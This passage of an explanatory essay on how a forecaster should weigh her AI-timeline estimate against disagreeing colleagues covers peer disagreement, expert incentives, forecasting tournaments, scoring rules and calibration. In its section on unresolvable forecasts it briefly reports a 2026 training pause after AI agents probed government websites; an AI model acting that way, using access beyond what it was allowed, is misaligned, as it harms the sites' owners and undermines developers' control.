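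Two people can disagree about AI timelines in much the same way. Suppose our forecaster thinks that larger training runs will keep producing large gains, that AI systems will soon do most AI research, and that firms will quickly adopt whatever works. A colleague thinks that the gains from scale are running out, that chip shortages and slow experiments will hold back automated research, and that firms need decades to reorganize. Each believes the other is wrong about three questions that bear on the date, so neither expects the other to be right about the date.

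Their disagreement may be narrower than it looks, though. She is forecasting when a system will be able to do any desk job, and a system could have that ability before any firm used it. How fast firms adopt AI affects when it transforms the economy, but it bears on her forecast through the revenue that pays for larger training runs. Suppose she gives an 85% chance that scaling will continue to work for long enough and, if it does, a 70% chance that automated research will then produce the system by the end of 2028, which makes her forecast about 60%. Her colleague's figures are 40% and 25%, which makes his 10%. If new results raised his figure for scaling to 85%, his forecast would rise to about 21%, and they would disagree only about automated research.

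They also have some ways to judge each other's reliability that don't depend on the disputed question, which Ann and Beth lack. Each may have written down, a year ago, what the next models would score on a benchmark or how much money AI companies would earn, and they can compare those predictions without first agreeing about 2028. They may still disagree about which predictions matter, particularly if he thinks benchmarks are weak evidence. Elga notices the same difficulty with Ann, who could rate Beth on her mathematics but would then need a view about whether mathematical ability predicts good ethical judgement.

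Elga says the exception applies only to very deep disagreements. If Ann and Beth shared most of their politics and differed only over abortion and a few related questions, Ann would have to give Beth's view significant weight. Erdil traces most of his disagreement with Kokotajlo to a single hypothesis about software, so the exception probably doesn't cover them. Our forecaster could use the exception against all nine of her colleagues only if she disagreed with each of them about nearly everything relevant.

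The exception also has the awkward consequence that forecasters with short timelines could defer only to one another, as could those with long timelines, because people tend to count as peers those who already agree with them. Both groups might sincerely believe that they were conciliating. Elga replies that everyone should still listen to opposing arguments, and that people rarely agree with their own side about everything. But he accepts that, in practice, his view means deferring most to people who think as you do. If someone has been wrong often enough about related questions, her disagreement should even make you more confident.

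### When to expect the experts to be wrong

Our forecaster would have a better reason to keep her 60% if she could explain why nine competent people were wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist who had long written about the dangers of advanced AI, suggests in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) looking to their incentives for an explanation.

The opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, extends the idea of an efficient market to other institutions. If a company's shares were obviously too cheap, people who noticed would buy them and push the price up, so an amateur shouldn't expect to find such a bargain. But this reasoning fails where nobody can profit by correcting a mistake. Yudkowsky's example is the Bank of Japan, whose monetary policy he thought was far too tight. Outsiders who saw the error couldn't overrule the bank, and its governors didn't earn more if the economy grew.

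Yudkowsky gives three kinds of cause for such failures. The people who make a decision may not benefit from a good one. People who know something may be unable to convince those who need to know it. Or everyone may be stuck in a bad Nash equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour.

All three problems could affect forecasts of AI timelines. Someone who tells a survey that AGI will arrive in 2050 will probably have retired before anyone can score the answer, so she faces no penalty for carelessness. Staff at AI companies have seen unreleased systems, but outsiders can't check their reports and know that the staff benefit from excitement about AI. An academic who privately expects AGI in 2029 might say 2040 because he expects his colleagues to find the earlier date eccentric, even though several of them are also giving later dates than they believe. Investors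 can make money by being right early, but share prices also depend on competition and on who captures the profits, so you can't infer a date from them.

The academic's incentive makes published timelines too long, and the company employee's makes them too short. People with either long or short timelines can therefore use Yudkowsky's test to dismiss the group that disagrees with them.

Even when the test works, it helps an outlier less than she may think. Suppose our forecaster at first thinks the evidence is equally likely to support her 60% or her colleagues' 10%, and she treats the nine colleagues as a single group. If the evidence supports 10%, there is a 90% chance that the group will say 10%. If it supports 60%, there is a 20% chance that the group will say 10%. Once the group says 10%, the chance that her own reading is right falls to about 18%, and her forecast falls to about 19%.

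Now suppose she discovers that the group has strong professional reasons to sound cautious, so that there is a 70% chance it would say 10% even if the evidence supported 60%. The chance that her reading is right is now 44%, and her forecast is about 32%. If the group would have said 10% whatever the evidence supported, she could ignore it completely, but her forecast would still be only 35%, because discrediting the experts just restores her initial confidence in her own reading. To raise her forecast to 60%, she needs good first-order reasons.

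### The crank's version of the argument

Someone who believes he has invented a perpetual motion machine can reason in the same way. He can point out that physicists depend on grants, that journals reward orthodoxy, and that professors gain nothing by admitting that an amateur has beaten them. Some of this may be true. In *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson praises the book and describes its subject as when, if ever, you can justifiably act as if you know better than the leading experts. Anyone who thinks they do know better has to explain how they differ from the inventor.

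Having a story about the experts' incentives does little to distinguish dissenters who are right from those who are wrong. Suppose that 5 out of 100 people who reject an expert consensus are right. All five can describe a real problem with the experts' incentives, but so can 60 of the other 95. Having such a story therefore raises someone's chance of being right only from 5% to about 8%. Suppose instead that four of the five could persuade an expert to concede a specific mistake, but only five of the 95 could. Someone who does this has a 44% chance of being right. These numbers are invented, but they show why evidence that a crank would find hard to produce is much stronger than a story that many wrong dissenters could also tell.

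Our forecaster might feel no different if she were a crank. Kelly says that good and bad reasoning can come with the same feeling of certainty. He denies that this makes them equally good, which seems right, but the forecaster still can't use the feeling to tell which kind of reasoning she has done. He describes a student who starts a seminar thinking that a classmate is her peer and gradually decides that his arguments are flimsy. The student may be right to downgrade him if his arguments really are flimsy, but not if she is too dogmatic to see their merits, and the two situations may seem the same to her.

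A forecaster who thinks incentives have biased the experts who disagree with her can ask whether the same explanation would discredit experts she trusts. If it would apply equally well to doctors and bridge engineers, it isn't a special reason to doubt AI forecasters. She can also apply it to herself, since she may have friends who admire short timelines or a job that depends on them. But if she is dogmatic, she can answer these questions dogmatically. To find out whether she is, she needs evidence that doesn't depend on her own judgement, such as a critic's verdict or the result of a prediction.

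In the last chapter, *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, Yudkowsky calls both modesty and immodesty bad heuristics, because people who use either to correct a real fault are liable to overcorrect. He would rather people thought less about how impressive they are and more about the details of the problem. He also warns that somebody else may be able to exploit a failing system even though you can't. So even if the experts are wrong about AI timelines, our forecaster may not be the person who can correct them.

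### Reporting two forecasts

Our forecaster can publish her 60% without betting on it, by calling it her independent impression and giving a lower number as her all-things-considered view. Publishing both would be useful to other people even if conciliators are right about what she should believe, because forecasters who report only their all-things-considered views can mislead one another.

Suppose many people each study a yes-or-no question privately, and each has a two-in-three chance of reaching the right conclusion. They announce their answers in turn, and everyone hears the earlier answers. If the first two people both say yes, a third person whose own research points to no should still say yes, since two conclusions outweigh one. The fourth person is in the same position, because the third person would have said yes whatever their research showed. Everyone after that says yes too,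 which economists call an information cascade.

The first two people are both wrong one time in nine. If they disagree, their answers cancel out and the next two people start from the same position. Overall, the group has a one-in-five chance of settling on the wrong answer, and adding more people doesn't reduce it. If 101 people reported their private conclusions instead, the majority would be wrong less than once in a thousand times. Each person in the cascade gives the answer most likely to be right, but in doing so withholds information that would have helped the others.

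A hundred people who say yes may be expressing only two independent opinions if most of them are deferring to others. Published timelines can mislead readers in the same way when forecasters defer to one another without disclosing it. Scott Alexander avoids this problem by telling readers that he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project.

Deference can also reduce how much research gets done. Elga mentions that people might adopt the combined opinion of their peers instead of doing the hard work of thinking a question through. If everybody did this, there would be no opinions worth combining. Kelly adds that disagreement now may lead to better evidence later, since inquiry may go best when the people doing it hold a range of opinions. Actual dissenters can also get others to take seriously an argument they would otherwise have passed over.

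Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote in a comment on Ord's essay for Forethought that he usually states probabilities somewhat closer to the view he would hold without deferring to anyone, to avoid deference cascades. He finds it hard to separate that view completely from the one he reaches by deferring, since his own view comes partly from talking to many different people. Deferring makes his distribution a bit wider and his median later, but it also raises his probability of very short timelines. He doesn't think the difference matters much.

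His practice makes a cascade less likely, but a number between the two views is hard for others to use. Readers who want to combine forecasts can't tell how much of it is Greenblatt's own judgement, and those who want his best estimate have to guess how far to adjust it. Publishing two numbers would serve both groups better. For example, if our forecaster accepted the linear pool, she could publish 60% as her own reading of the evidence and 15% as the probability at which she would bet.

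## The view that track records should decide

A forecaster who suspects that she is dogmatic can check how her earlier forecasts turned out. On the track-record view, she should decide how far to trust herself and her colleagues mainly from their scores on questions whose outcomes are now known. Supporters think that persuasive reasons and impressive credentials are poor guides to who will be right, since plenty of people who turn out to be wrong have both. If she has clearly outscored her nine colleagues on similar questions, she can stay fairly close to 60%, but if they have outscored her, she should move most of the way to 10%.

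### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson could justifiably trust one of two experts who contradict each other. He lists five kinds of evidence she might have: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, other people's appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their past records.

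Laypeople have trouble using experts' arguments to choose between them because they usually can't check the premises. If one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, Goldman counts that as some evidence that the first has greater expertise, though he warns that coaching can make speakers seem better informed than they are. A majority of experts may only be repeating what a few leaders think. Credentials mostly show that established experts believe someone has mastered their methods and accepts what they regard as the basic facts, so credentials can't reveal a mistake that the whole field makes.

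Experts' interests are often easier to find out about, and they can matter a lot. Goldman cites research on reports about new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Knowing experts' interests doesn't help much when both experts have something to gain.

Goldman thinks past records may be the best evidence a layperson can get. He points out that people who can't answer a field's questions now may still be able to check an expert's answers later, when the questions have become easy. Ordinary people can't say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone on the street there that day will be able to. If someone keeps getting such questions right in advance, a layperson can infer that they have special knowledge, even without knowing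 how they do it.

Some successes are better evidence of skill than others. A doctor who picks the right medicine from tens of thousands probably didn't guess, and the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the Moon certainly didn't. But someone who gives a 70% chance to an event that then happens could easily have guessed, so a layperson needs to see many more of her forecasts before judging her skill.

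Scores on resolved questions let our forecaster judge her colleagues without assuming that her own views about AI are right. Since she isn't a layperson, she could instead rate them by how often they agree with her about AI, which Goldman calls direct calibration, but that would be circular.

Goldman admits that track records are often unavailable. A juror, for example, can't look up how often two rival expert witnesses have been right. Goldman suggests that a few proven experts can make others more credible, because the people they have trained or vouched for probably share some of their expertise.

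### Tetlock's experts

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested experts' forecasts on a large scale. He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on subjects such as wars, emerging markets and the stability of multi-ethnic states, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014). The experts forecast up to five years ahead. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) gives examples of questions from 1988, including whether apartheid would end without violence and whether a coup would remove Gorbachev.

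The experts Tetlock studied often struggled to beat simple statistical models, and sometimes chance. He called those who preferred one big explanation "hedgehogs" and those who combined many smaller ones "foxes", and the foxes did better. Experts with a strong need for firm conclusions were especially likely to exaggerate how well they had done on long-range forecasts in their own specialty.

The study shows that credentials don't guarantee accuracy, but it is weaker evidence of how accurate a motivated expert could be. People often cite it as proof that experts are no better than random guessers, which Tetlock and colleagues think goes too far, because the study wasn't designed to draw out anyone's best forecasts. The experts took part anonymously, and nobody publicly won or lost.

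Tetlock also found that experts had standard excuses for failed predictions. They said the event had almost happened or would still happen eventually. Someone who expected AGI by 2028 can use the second excuse for decades unless she has written down a probability and a date.

Vague wording makes a wrong forecast even easier to excuse. Tetlock and colleagues note that "might happen" can mean anything from a 10% to a 90% chance. In 1961, American military chiefs told President Kennedy that the planned Bay of Pigs invasion had a "fair chance" of success. Kennedy took this as encouragement, but the man who wrote the words later said he had meant odds of three to one against (AI Impacts, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*).

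### The Good Judgment tournaments

In 2011, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started a tournament in which five university-based groups competed to make the most accurate forecasts. *Forecasting Tournaments* describes questions about oil prices, clashes in the East China Sea and changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. Most questions resolved within twelve months, according to *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*.

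The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. Its best method of combining volunteers' forecasts was on the right side of 50% on 86.2% of all daily forecasts. It beat the simple average of untrained volunteers working alone by 60%, and the other groups by 40%. The project also randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or with others. Training improved accuracy by about 10%, as did working in teams or prediction markets.

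Recruiting and keeping better forecasters accounted for roughly another 10% of the project's advantage, while better statistical methods for combining forecasts added 35%. These figures only partly support the track-record view, since combining forecasts seems to have helped more than choosing the right people. However, AI Impacts notes that individual superforecasters did almost as well as the combined forecasts, and that the combining method gave more weight to better forecasters.

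The best forecasters tend to keep doing well on new questions, which suggests they aren't just lucky. Mellers, Stone and colleagues studied more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 events over two years, and found that individual differences in accuracy were surprisingly consistent. Daniel Kokotajlo's review for AI Impacts gives a correlation of 0.65 between volunteers' accuracy in one year and the next. On average, someone who was two standard deviations better than the typical volunteer in one year would be about 1.3 standard deviations better in the next.

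Kokotajlo also ranked the factors associated with good forecasting by a rough combination of importance and confidence. He put past performance in the same broad domain first and domain expertise sixth.

Each year the project put its top 2% of volunteers, the superforecasters, into elite teams. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, an article on the project's winning strategy, reports that they kept up their accuracy for two consecutive years. Some of the experts the organisers consulted had expected them to fall back towards the average.

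Roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. If scores had followed a bell curve with a year-to-year correlation of 0.65, only about 27% of the top 2% would have stayed there. Working on elite teams may explain part of the difference, because it gave superforecasters better colleagues and perhaps more motivation. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well superforecasters would have done without the label, or how well ordinary volunteers would have done with it.

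Superforecasters had a large advantage over regular forecasters. AI Impacts, citing Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, reports that they predicted events 300 days away more accurately than regular forecasters predicted events 100 days away. Tetlock said in a seminar that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from events that wouldn't about as well 400 days ahead as regular people could 80 days ahead. In his earlier study, though, experts' accuracy had declined towards chance by five years out. The superforecaster results don't show whether skill over a few hundred days carries over to AI timelines.

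None of this shows that people with good records generally beat domain experts. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the research, found surprisingly few direct comparisons, many of them poor. In the best comparison, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. The people with the best records may also be experts, so our forecaster can't dismiss her colleagues' knowledge of AI just because it isn't a forecasting score.

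### Why honest forecasts score best

Forecasters need a scoring rule that doesn't reward them for exaggerating. The Brier score meets this requirement. Suppose someone believes that an event has probability p but says q. Her expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

She can't change the first term on the right, and the second is smallest when q equals p. If she believes 70% and says 70%, she expects a score of 0.21. If she says 60% or 80%, she expects 0.22, which is worse. Mellers, Stone and colleagues count both possible outcomes in the score, so their figures for yes-or-no questions are twice as large, but the best forecast is the same.

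A simpler rule might set the penalty equal to the distance between the forecast and the outcome. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely would then expect a penalty of 0.42 if she says 70% but only 0.30 if she says 100%, so she would do better by pretending to be certain.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Scores are zero or negative, and higher is better. If she believes an event has probability p and reports q, her expected score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope in q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above it, so her expected score is again highest when she reports p.

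The two rules differ most in how they treat people who were nearly certain and wrong. Suppose one forecaster gave a 1% chance to an event that happened, and another gave it 0.1%. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9. Someone who had said 0% would score minus infinity on the logarithmic rule, and no number of later successes could make up for it. If very capable AI arrives in 2028, people who thought it practically impossible will therefore get much worse logarithmic scores than people who thought it unlikely.

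Both rules can still reward exaggeration if people care only about coming first. In a contest with a thousand entrants and ten independent events, each with a 70% chance of happening, an entrant who says 100% every time has about a 3% chance of a perfect score, which would beat everyone who honestly said 70%. Her chance of beating them is much better than one in a thousand, although her average score will be worse.

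### Calibration and resolution

A Brier score combines several things, and it helps to separate them. Group a person's forecasts by the probability she stated, so that all her 60% forecasts are together, all her 10% forecasts are together, and so on. Her score then equals

calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

The calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the events given that probability happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between how often the events at each stated probability happened and the base rate, which is how often events happened overall. High resolution means that the forecaster gave different probabilities to events that happened and events that didn't. The uncertainty term is b(1 − b), where b is the base rate. It depends only on the questions, so it is the same for everyone who answers them.

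The table shows three people who answer the same 100 questions, of which 30 turn out to be yes.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 30% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Says 60% on 40 questions, 24 of which happen, and 10% on the other 60, 6 of which happen | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Says 100% on the same 40 questions and 0% on the other 60 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

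A forecaster who always states the base rate is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can learn from her forecasts which events are more likely than others. She could truthfully claim to be well calibrated on AI questions without any insight into AI. Calibration alone is therefore a poor reason to trust someone's timeline.

The overconfident forecaster sorts the questions just as well as the informative one, but she scores worse than someone who repeats the base rate. People who knew her full record, not just her total score, could still use her forecasts. They could treat her 100% as 60% and her 0% as 10%, which would give them a score of 0.15.

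Scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable. If only 5% of events happen, someone who says 5% every time scores 0.0475, which looks far better than the informative forecaster's 0.15. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) describes how the 2011 tournament avoided this problem by having every research group work on the same questions. Two people who have each published a few predictions about AI have usually chosen their own questions, and one may have chosen easier ones.

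### How long a record has to be

Suppose the events in a set of independent questions happen 70% of the time. One forecaster says 70% each time and another says 60%. The first forecaster is better, but an observer who sees only the results will need many of them to tell that.

The difference between two people's logarithmic scores is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the outcomes were on one person's forecasts than on the other's. When an event happens, the 70% forecaster gains ln(0.7/0.6), or 0.1542. The units are called nats. When an event doesn't happen, she loses ln(0.4/0.3), or 0.2877. Her average gain per question is

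0.7 × 0.1542 − 0.3 × 0.2877 = 0.0216 nats.

An observer might reasonably ask for a likelihood ratio of 20 before favouring her strongly. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.00, and dividing that by 0.0216 gives about 139 questions. Someone with ten resolved forecasts a year would need about fourteen years to reach that number. After 139 questions, the worse forecaster would still be ahead about one time in ten.

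With ten questions, the expected gain is only 0.216 nats, or a likelihood ratio of 1.24. At that ratio, an observer who began with no preference would be 55% confident in the better forecaster. The worse forecaster would be ahead 35% of the time. Even if all ten events happened, the likelihood ratio would be only 4.7, which would make the observer about 82% confident.

Our forecaster can use these numbers to see how much her record should affect her timeline. We assume that either she or her colleagues have been reading the evidence correctly, on earlier questions as well as this one, and start with a one-in-ten chance that it is her. This gives the same 15% forecast as the linear pool. A record that favours her by 1.24 to one raises her chance of being right to 12% and her forecast to 16%. A record that favours her by 20 to one raises her chance of being right to 69% and her forecast to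 44%. So ten slightly better forecasts barely change her forecast, and even an excellent record wouldn't bring it back to 60%.

Much shorter records can be enough if people disagree more sharply. Suppose she had said 60% and her colleagues had said 10% on each of several other, independent questions. If 60% was right, she would gain an average of 0.75 nats per question and need about four questions to reach an expected gain of 3 nats. If 10% was right, her colleagues would gain an average of 0.55 nats per question and need about six.

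Questions like that are hard to find, though, because people with very different timelines may expect similar benchmark results. Someone who wants a useful record has to look for questions on which forecasters disagree.

The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, which forecasts about AI often aren't. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures had gone at roughly 65% of the pace predicted in the project's own AI 2027 scenario. This is valuable feedback, and few forecasters give critics so much to check. But a general slowdown could have held back several of those measures at once, so an observer shouldn't count each shortfall as a separate failure. If ten outcomes each have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, their average is about as noisy as the average of two independent outcomes.

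### Overconfidence and ten resolved forecasts

Ten results can be much more useful for detecting gross overconfidence. Late in 2024, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked his readers for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030. He asked for 90% intervals, meaning ranges that should contain the true answer nine times in ten.

In one question, readers gave a range for the percentage of human participants that the best off-the-shelf AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. Carlini (2025) reports in *AI forecasting retrospective* that the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could contain the answer, whatever it turned out to be, even though anyone could have guaranteed being right by answering "0 to 100%".

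Carlini could therefore find evidence of overconfidence before anyone knew any of the answers. He found it on every question. One question wouldn't have been enough, because the same event can surprise a whole group of well-calibrated people. He thinks the overconfidence affects both people who expect AGI to put everyone out of work and people who dismiss AI as a fad. His readers chose to take part and may not resemble professional forecasters, and the results don't show which individuals were overconfident.

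A forecaster can check her calibration once ten of her 90% intervals have resolved. Suppose five of them contain the true answer. If each interval had a 90% chance of containing the answer, the chance of getting exactly five would be about 0.15%. If the intervals were so narrow that each had only a 50% chance, it would be about 25%. The result is about 165 times as likely on the second hypothesis, so she has good reason to widen her intervals, but ten questions are far too few to show whether she is slightly better than a colleague.

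People can learn to do better. Tetlock and colleagues report that the Good Judgment forecasters were about as free of overconfidence as weather forecasters, who are known for their calibration. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* notes that overconfidence depends on how often people get feedback and what kind. A weather forecaster can check a forecast the next day, but someone who forecasts the arrival of AGI has to make other, shorter-term forecasts to get that kind of practice. She should choose ones that don't all depend on the same few model releases.

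## The view that nobody can tell before the event

Sceptics think that nobody can know before the end of 2028 whether our forecaster or her colleagues have the better forecast, and that arguing about it before then is mostly a waste of effort. They deny that anything she can find out now bears on whether her 60% is right. She assumes that something does, whether she defers to her colleagues, trusts her own reasons or compares track records.

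Their main reason is that nobody has a record of forecasting an event that can happen only once, and Sarma and colleagues warn that skill on other questions may not carry over. Someone could be well calibrated about whether an AI system will pass a certain test by next year but badly calibrated about when AI will match human ability in general. AI researchers may be poor forecasters, and superforecasters may know too little about AI. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each group.

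The average depends on how the forecasts are weighted. Suppose our forecaster is an AI researcher who gives 60%, and a superforecaster gives 10%. The average is 47.5% if her forecast gets three quarters of the weight, and 22.5% if his does. A sceptic would say that choosing between these averages is guesswork.

### Ninety-five old predictions

The history of AI forecasting seems to support the sceptics. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 AI predictions going back to 1950. Ninety-five gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint if the prediction was a range. If someone had given a date only for partial AI or for superintelligence, he used that date without correcting it.

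Gaps of fifty years between expert predictions were common. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts seemed to add nothing. They also tested the suspicion that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, but only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's life expectancy.

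The comparison of experts with non-experts was based on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column showing whether a prediction relied on "expert authority". An AI researcher who argued for his predicted date could therefore count as a non-expert, and an outsider who relied on researchers' opinions could count as an expert. Five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that they made the mistake.

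Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them. People working specifically on general AI put it 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The data are sparse, but the groups now seem to differ. Sarma and colleagues, who had language models draft most of their review, still quote the original finding without mentioning the correction.

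The comparison with failed predictions is also weaker than it looks. A prediction made in 1970 that AI was 80 years away couldn't have failed by 2012, so the failures had to come from people who expected AI fairly soon.

Even if both criticisms are right, the predicted dates still vary widely. Since the predictions contradict one another, many must be wrong by decades. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) accepts this but notes that the combined distribution could still be informative. It also estimates that median predictions are about two decades earlier because optimists are more likely to become AI experts. If that estimate is roughly right, a reader could correct for the bias, which a thorough sceptic would say is impossible.

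### When expert judgement deserves trust

Psychologists have a more general explanation of why experts might be bad at timelines. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions almost instantly. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed that intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the expert has had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise appears only under conditions researchers can specify.

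Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though they couldn't at first explain how. They had seen many sick babies and had soon found out which ones were infected. Kahneman and Klein think that long-range political forecasters meet neither condition, since history depends on too many accidents and the outcomes come too late for anyone to learn much from them. They wrote before the Good Judgment tournaments, in which people showed real skill at forecasting political events, but mostly only months ahead.

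Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, also argued that competence depends on the task. According to Kahneman and Klein, he found good performance among astronomers, test pilots and livestock judges, and poor performance among stockbrokers, psychiatrists and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors were in both groups because they were good at some parts of their work and bad at others.

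AI researchers may be like the auditors. Someone who trains models can guess how the next one will perform and check the answer within weeks, but she gets no such feedback on a forecast about 2040. She may feel equally sure of both forecasts. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence often depends on how well someone's information fits together, which is a poor guide to how good the information is. When Armstrong and Sotala compared AI timelines with a list of conditions based partly on Shanteau's work, the only clearly favourable one was that people expect some errors.

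Using an explicit model instead of intuition can help a forecaster. Kahneman and Klein report that simple formulas often beat experts where the cues are weak, because formulas apply the cues consistently. But building such a formula takes many similar cases with known outcomes, and there are no past arrivals of very capable AI to use.

Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who was good at guessing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his guesses by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he infected them. AI forecasts can affect outcomes too, though less directly. Sarma and colleagues note that a forecast of an early date may attract money and talent that speed up development, or prompt regulation that slows it down. If AI arrives in 2028 partly because investors believed it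 would, our forecaster's success is weaker evidence that she understood the technology.

### Probabilities without a basis

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, ask how a forecaster could justify a probability to someone who doubts it. They discuss the risk that AI causes human extinction and object only to using such probabilities in public policy.

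An inductive justification relies on similar past cases. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the records of comparable drivers, but nothing comparable to extinction by AI has happened. A deductive justification relies on a trustworthy theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can calculate how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. Narayanan and Kapoor see no equivalent theory of how AI and its governance will develop.

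That leaves subjective judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider guesswork. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, even though the participants had spent months trying to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can tell from track records whom to believe either, because overestimating the chance of very rare events barely affects a forecaster's score. Underestimates are easier to catch, since the logarithmic score heavily penalizes anyone who rules out an event that then happens. They imagine a perfect forecaster and a rival who is just as good except that she never gives a probability below 1%. With the logarithmic score, an observer would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the perfect forecaster ahead.

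That calculation doesn't apply to our forecaster, because a few suitable questions can separate people who say 60% from people who say 10%. Timelines also have somewhat more inductive support, from trends in computing power and investment, though forecasters still have to judge how much of each the system she is forecasting will require. Narayanan and Kapoor set a high standard because governments owe citizens a justification for restricting their freedom. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers, so their argument gives our forecaster little reason to ignore her own 60% when she plans her career.

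### Forecasts that never resolve

Even at the end of 2028, we might not be able to tell whether the forecast was right. If our forecaster's 60% is conditional on no deliberate slowdown, nobody can score it once a slowdown occurs.

AI developers slowed some of their work in 2026. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training again and said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026).

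These pauses may or may not count as the kind of slowdown forecasters had in mind. The AI Futures Project's assumption rules out only a "substantial" slowdown. If our forecaster's system arrives in the spring of 2029, she can blame the pauses for the delay, and her colleagues can reply that pauses of a few weeks made no difference. She could prevent some of this argument by stating in advance what would void her forecast, such as a halt of more than three months at the two leading companies.

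Her condition also has two possible meanings. She might mean that the system would have a 60% chance of arriving in time if nobody intervened, or that it arrives in time in 60% of the futures in which nobody intervenes. These differ if rapid progress makes a slowdown more likely. Suppose she believes the first claim, and also thinks there is a 50% chance of a slowdown if AI is on course to arrive by 2028 and a 10% chance if it isn't. Out of 100 possible futures, 66 then have no slowdown, and the system arrives in time in 30 of those, or about 45%. Her forecast can be scored only in futures without a slowdown, so she should publish 45%. If she publishes 60%, she will look overconfident even if her view of the technology is correct.

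A different problem is that a vague threshold lets both sides claim to have won. Sarma and colleagues describe AI abilities as jagged, meaning a system may write expert code but fail at simple physical reasoning. A system that beats people in 80% of domains might be close to general intelligence or far from it, depending on which domains remain. Suppose a system can do nine desk jobs in ten by December 2028. Our forecaster may say the event has practically happened, and her colleagues may reply that it hasn't, because she said "any desk job".

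Precise definitions solve this problem, but often by replacing the question people care about with a different one. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a Metaculus question on whether machines will reach parity with human intelligence before 2040, to which more than 1,300 forecasters collectively gave a 96% chance. The question defines parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the forecast but think that passing those exams would mean little for policy. People could all agree on that forecast and still disagree widely about when AI will be able to do their jobs.

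### What forecasters can learn before the event

We can already compare how well two forecasts fit what has happened so far, even though nobody can score a forecast for 2028 yet. Suppose our forecaster and her colleagues hold the log-normal timelines described earlier, with medians of 1.6 and 5.6 years. She gives a 27% chance that the system will arrive within a year, and they give 1.6%. If a year passes without it, that outcome was about 1.35 times as likely on their view as on hers. This is weak evidence against her forecast, and someone who began with even odds between the two views would now give hers a 43% chance of being right.

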